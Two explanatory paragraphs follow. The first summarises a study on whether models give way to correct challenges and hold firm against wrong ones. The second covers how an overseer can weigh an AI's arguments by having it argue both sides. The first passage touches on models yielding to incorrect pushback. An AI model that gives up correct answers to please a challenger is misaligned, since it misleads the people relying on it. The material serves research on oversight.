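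A good reasoner should give way to a correct challenge and resist a wrong one. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) tested this skill by asking models questions with known answers and challenging their first responses. Training models for accuracy alone improved their first answers but not this skill, which did improve when models were trained on disagreements between their own answers. The skill can't be scored this way on contested questions, because people don't agree on which challenges are correct.

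A good defence should count for less the more easily the model could have defended the opposite verdict. Barstad's idea of asking an AI to argue for both a claim and its opposite is useful here too. If a defence of keeping the limit at 50 holds up equally well under the same critical questions, neither defence is a reason to prefer its verdict. If one relies on a false premise or contradicts itself, the overseer should reject it, but there may still be a better argument for the same conclusion.
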